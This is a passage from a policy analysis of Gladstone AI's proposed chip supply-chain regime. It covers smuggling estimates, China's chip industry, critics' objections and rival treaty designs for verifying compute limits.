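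European governments object most strongly to being compelled. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who also offered closer coordination on equal terms. On paper, the ASCCR is much closer to what he wants than the MATCH Act. But negotiated controls are slow, and a government that is free to refuse may well do so when its most valuable company stands to lose a fifth of its sales. The United States is also poorly placed to negotiate. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau has lost many of the experts who handled earlier deals and has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments.

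### How many chips get through?

Nobody knows exactly how many controlled chips are smuggled into China. In late 2024, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a more thorough and much higher estimate. It puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with 90 percent confidence. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The upper part of this range depends on guesses about undetected smuggling, but the lower end is well supported, since indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling.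 Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believes computers with his company's chips are being smuggled. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

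Even the low estimate is more than 260 times the 1,100 chips in the breakout example. Controls that let this many chips through could not keep a large state from training a GPT-4-class model within 18 months. They can still make it harder to assemble the very large clusters that the newest models need, because smuggled chips arrive in batches, through middlemen, and without the manufacturer's support.

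### Have the controls strengthened China's chip industry?

China is trying to build its own chip supply chain, a reaction that Gladstone AI had feared from other countries. Its largest chip designer, Huawei, expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and projected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In December 2025 the Chinese government began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

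Huawei's shipment figures make the company look stronger than it is. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. But The Decoder reports that much of that supply came from a stockpile of 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits) that TSMC had made in Taiwan. Huawei had obtained these dies by getting around the export controls.

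Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia and may be falling further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US policy institute, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's output and the speed of its chips are growing faster. Epoch AI expects the figure to be below 4 percent in 2026. Huawei is limited mainly by its supply of fast memory. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

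The controls have probably strengthened Huawei's business, by removing its best competitor from a huge market, while limiting what it can make. It is hard to say how much of the growth in China's chip industry they caused, because the Chinese government wanted a domestic industry long before 2022. Chinese manufacturers still rely on foreign machines. According to CSIS, domestic producers meet only about 1 percent of China's need for lithography equipment, so the allies still have a great deal to withhold. But CSIS sees this dependence as a reason for the United States to sell China more critical technology, since a country loses its leverage when its customers learn to do without its products.

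## What did critics say, and how well do the objections hold?

Few people who commented on Gladstone AI's report in March 2024 mentioned the supply chain regime. The commenters argued mostly about extinction risk, the ceiling on training compute and the limits on open models. Mowshowitz, the main exception, supported the regime's goal but asked why China would ever agree to it, and by his account the full report doesn't answer the question.

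### Reactions to the report as a whole

Greg Allen, who ran an AI policy centre at CSIS, told TIME that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training runs above a set amount of compute. US policy at the time required more transparency from developers above certain thresholds, and Allen expected only an outside shock to turn those thresholds into a ban. Mowshowitz answered that a year or two earlier Allen would probably have dismissed a reporting threshold too. Allen has been right so far. The United States has no cap on training runs and has revoked the order that set the reporting thresholds.

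Allen also asked whether a ban on open models would send their developers to Europe, beyond the reach of American law. Mowshowitz predicted that the compute limits, at Gladstone's example levels, would similarly push development into Britain and other friendly countries. These are good objections to an American law on its own, but weaker against the whole plan, which would extend the same limits to other countries by treaty.

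The report's evidence drew sharper criticism. Gladstone AI had asked some technical experts how likely AI was to have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. One of the Harris brothers later said the team had asked only five to ten people, according to Krietzberg's article for the news site TheStreet, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, referred VentureBeat to a social media post that apparently criticised the survey as unscientific. Even Mowshowitz, who shares most of the authors' worries, thought their interviews would not persuade an informed sceptic. The critics were right about the survey, but the case for controlling chips doesn't depend on it.

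Krietzberg also objects that the report rests on dangers from AGI, which did not exist and many experts thought impossible. The report concedes that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, but adds that there is none that it would behave safely either. This lack of evidence is a real gap in the argument about loss of control. It matters less for weaponisation, since a model could help someone plan a cyber attack without matching people at everything.

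David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was one of the few outside experts to comment on the supply chain. He told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" but also real threats, and he approved of the five lines of effort and the recommendation to safeguard the supply chain. But the article describes that recommendation as a way to improve weak security at AI companies, so Bader may have been endorsing measures to prevent theft, not to deny chips to other countries. He doubted that governments could control AI at all and expected the rules, especially the international ones, to be among the hardest ever to write.

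The State Department did not comment on the report when TIME asked.

### The super PAC

On the day Gladstone released the report, its co-author Mark Beall launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It aimed to make AI safety a major issue in the 2024 elections and to get a law passed by the end of the year. It told TIME that it hoped to raise millions of dollars but did not disclose its funding commitments.

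VentureBeat found the timing of the committee's launch strange, since the report seemed non-political. Jeremie Harris answered that Beall ran the committee entirely independently and that Gladstone had no say in when it launched. He said that the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis", and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in the result.

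This answer applies better to the company than to Beall. He was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024, weeks before the company delivered the report, and he linked the two projects himself when he praised the report and added, "now, the real work begins". Readers have some reason, then, to treat the recommendations as advocacy. But Beall campaigned openly, and neither outlet reported any sign that donors had influenced the plan.

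### Why would China sign?

Mowshowitz sums up the regime as "AI for me (and my friends) but not for thee". The ASCCR would deny advanced chips to countries outside it, while the IAIA would need those countries to open their data centres to inspectors. A government that accepted inspection would give up some secrecy and restrain its own AI industry, with no guarantee in Gladstone's summary that it would get chips in return.

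Mowshowitz found no plan for China, whether it joins the arrangement or stays out. China would need a reason to join. If it stays out, the members must be able to ignore what it does, and Gladstone's compute limits would make that harder. The United States and its allies could otherwise try to stay far ahead, but under the limits they would all stop at the same ceiling, and an outsider could pass them with fairly modest hardware.

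At the same speed and utilisation as in the breakout calculation, 29,000 H100s would finish a training run at the example ceiling of 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. Those chips have a tenth of the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's lowest estimate. The members would have to cut China off almost completely and stop it from making good chips of its own, which Mowshowitz thought would be hard. He also warned that other countries would be less willing to accept lower limits.

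### Possible replies

The report's idea of licensing exports only for chips that can reveal large training runs partly answers this objection. It might let an outside country buy chips for ordinary uses while the allies watched for forbidden ones. Jeremie Harris told GZERO in 2024 that on-chip technology offered "new ways to verify adherence to international treaties". But he did not present it as something to offer China, and hardware that could reliably verify compliance is still years away.

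Belfield goes further and makes advanced chips the reward for accepting inspection. Chips suit this purpose because each generation is out of date within a few years, so buyers can't usefully stockpile them and a country that lost access would soon fall behind. There is also some evidence that such bargains work. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite research that found treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement.

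Denying a country chips can also pressure it to negotiate, but only if the government imposing the ban is willing to lift it in return for something. Belfield points out that the American controls of 2024 gave China no way to earn access. When the Trump administration later reopened some sales, it asked for a share of the proceeds, not for inspections. Waiting also weakens the pressure, because China's own chip industry is growing.

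The allies may not need China's signature. Scher and Thiergart write that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through strong export controls and very good security for model weights. Washington could then regulate its own developers without fear of their being overtaken, at least in the short term. Gladstone's first stage, with its quick American controls, would fit this approach, although the full plan ends in a treaty.

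However, the US lead over China may be short. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Tighter controls could give the allies more time, but would not be a permanent solution.

### Designs that give outsiders a reason to join

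Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement takes its central rule from Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Belfield would apply the same rule to large quantities of advanced chips. At first, only the main producers, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would have to take part. They would begin with a registry of chips, for which reports from six companies might be enough, and then add audits and security features on the chips. They would not withhold chips from states without certified regulation until the last phase.

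China could qualify in principle, but Belfield thinks the inspection agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because China objects to the export controls and Western countries fear espionage. He also wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be small and insignificant, which the later estimates contradict. His agreement therefore gives most chip importers a good reason to accept inspection, but it doesn't resolve the hardest case, China.

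Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, begin with that case. They want to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement would make the United States and China the first members of the governing council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

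The draft also includes export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, so it resembles an ASCCR with China as a founding member. China would get an equal say and some assurance that the United States was not racing ahead in secret. Both countries would have to give up a lot. The United States would lose its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and China could no longer train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Governments would accept this only if they saw superintelligence as a threat to themselves, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

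Other designs focus more on institutions or technology than on China. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause their development. They discuss attracting members with a shared research laboratory and by distributing AI technology to countries that are not at the forefront. They also review a proposal by Trager and others that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. China had no official safety institute in early 2025, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

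In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining export controls, production limits and a worldwide chip registry into a "Compute Pause Button". They describe how governments could stop dangerous training runs but explicitly do not assume that governments are ready to do so.

| Design | Who is inside | What members gain | What others can verify |
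|---|---|---|---|
| ASCCR with the IAIA | The United States, allies and partners in the ASCCR; IAIA membership not specified | Not specified in the summary | Compliance with agreed safeguards |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Chip producers, then any state with certified regulation | Advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits | National regulation, chip ownership |
| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Assurance about rivals, access to permitted AI | Chip locations, chip use, research |
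| AI safety treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | States linked by their safety institutes | Less risk, possibly shared research and technology | Models, security, company governance |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Ideally every country | A shared means of halting dangerous training | Chip production, sales and use |

### Is it fair to the countries left outside?

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. Belfield expects the same complaint about his agreement, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent limits on their access. The UAE also complicates Gladstone's proposal, because Gladstone counts it among the suppliers.

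The Trump administration gave diplomatic harm of this kind as one reason for withdrawing the Diffusion Framework, so the objection is more than theoretical. Belfield answers that any state could gain access by meeting the standard. This is fairer than the nuclear treaty, which used a cutoff date to decide which states it recognised as nuclear-armed, but the producers would still have most of the power to set the standard. The council that Scher and colleagues propose is even more unequal because it starts with only two governments. Gladstone's summary gives no standard for outsiders to meet, so the objection applies more strongly to the ASCCR than to Belfield's version.

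### The problems Gladstone left open

Harris and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that geopolitics may make coordination harder and that some of their recommendations "may be flawed". According to Mowshowitz, the full report has a short section on open challenges, including bad incentives, the lack of reliable verification and the effect of better algorithms. It also recognises the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to others. For example, the allies may see chip denial as a safety measure, but China has every reason to see it as an attempt to hold the country back.

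The nuclear precedent suggests that inspections would take a long time to negotiate. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for much of the Cold War. The US pharmaceutical industry also lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies would have similar fears about their data centres.

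Even willing governments would struggle to find hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that, as violations come to require less compute, enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. In Gladstone's 18-month example, inspectors would need to find about a ninth as many chips. Company records help, but Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them.

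The best argument for including supply chain controls in a treaty is that inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joined, if every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored facility. Yet only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include export controls on AI chips, and only two include them on chipmaking equipment. The ASCCR would concentrate on this neglected area. But tracking every new chip would also mean tracking the ones that China makes, and allied inspectors can't enter Chinese factories without China's permission.
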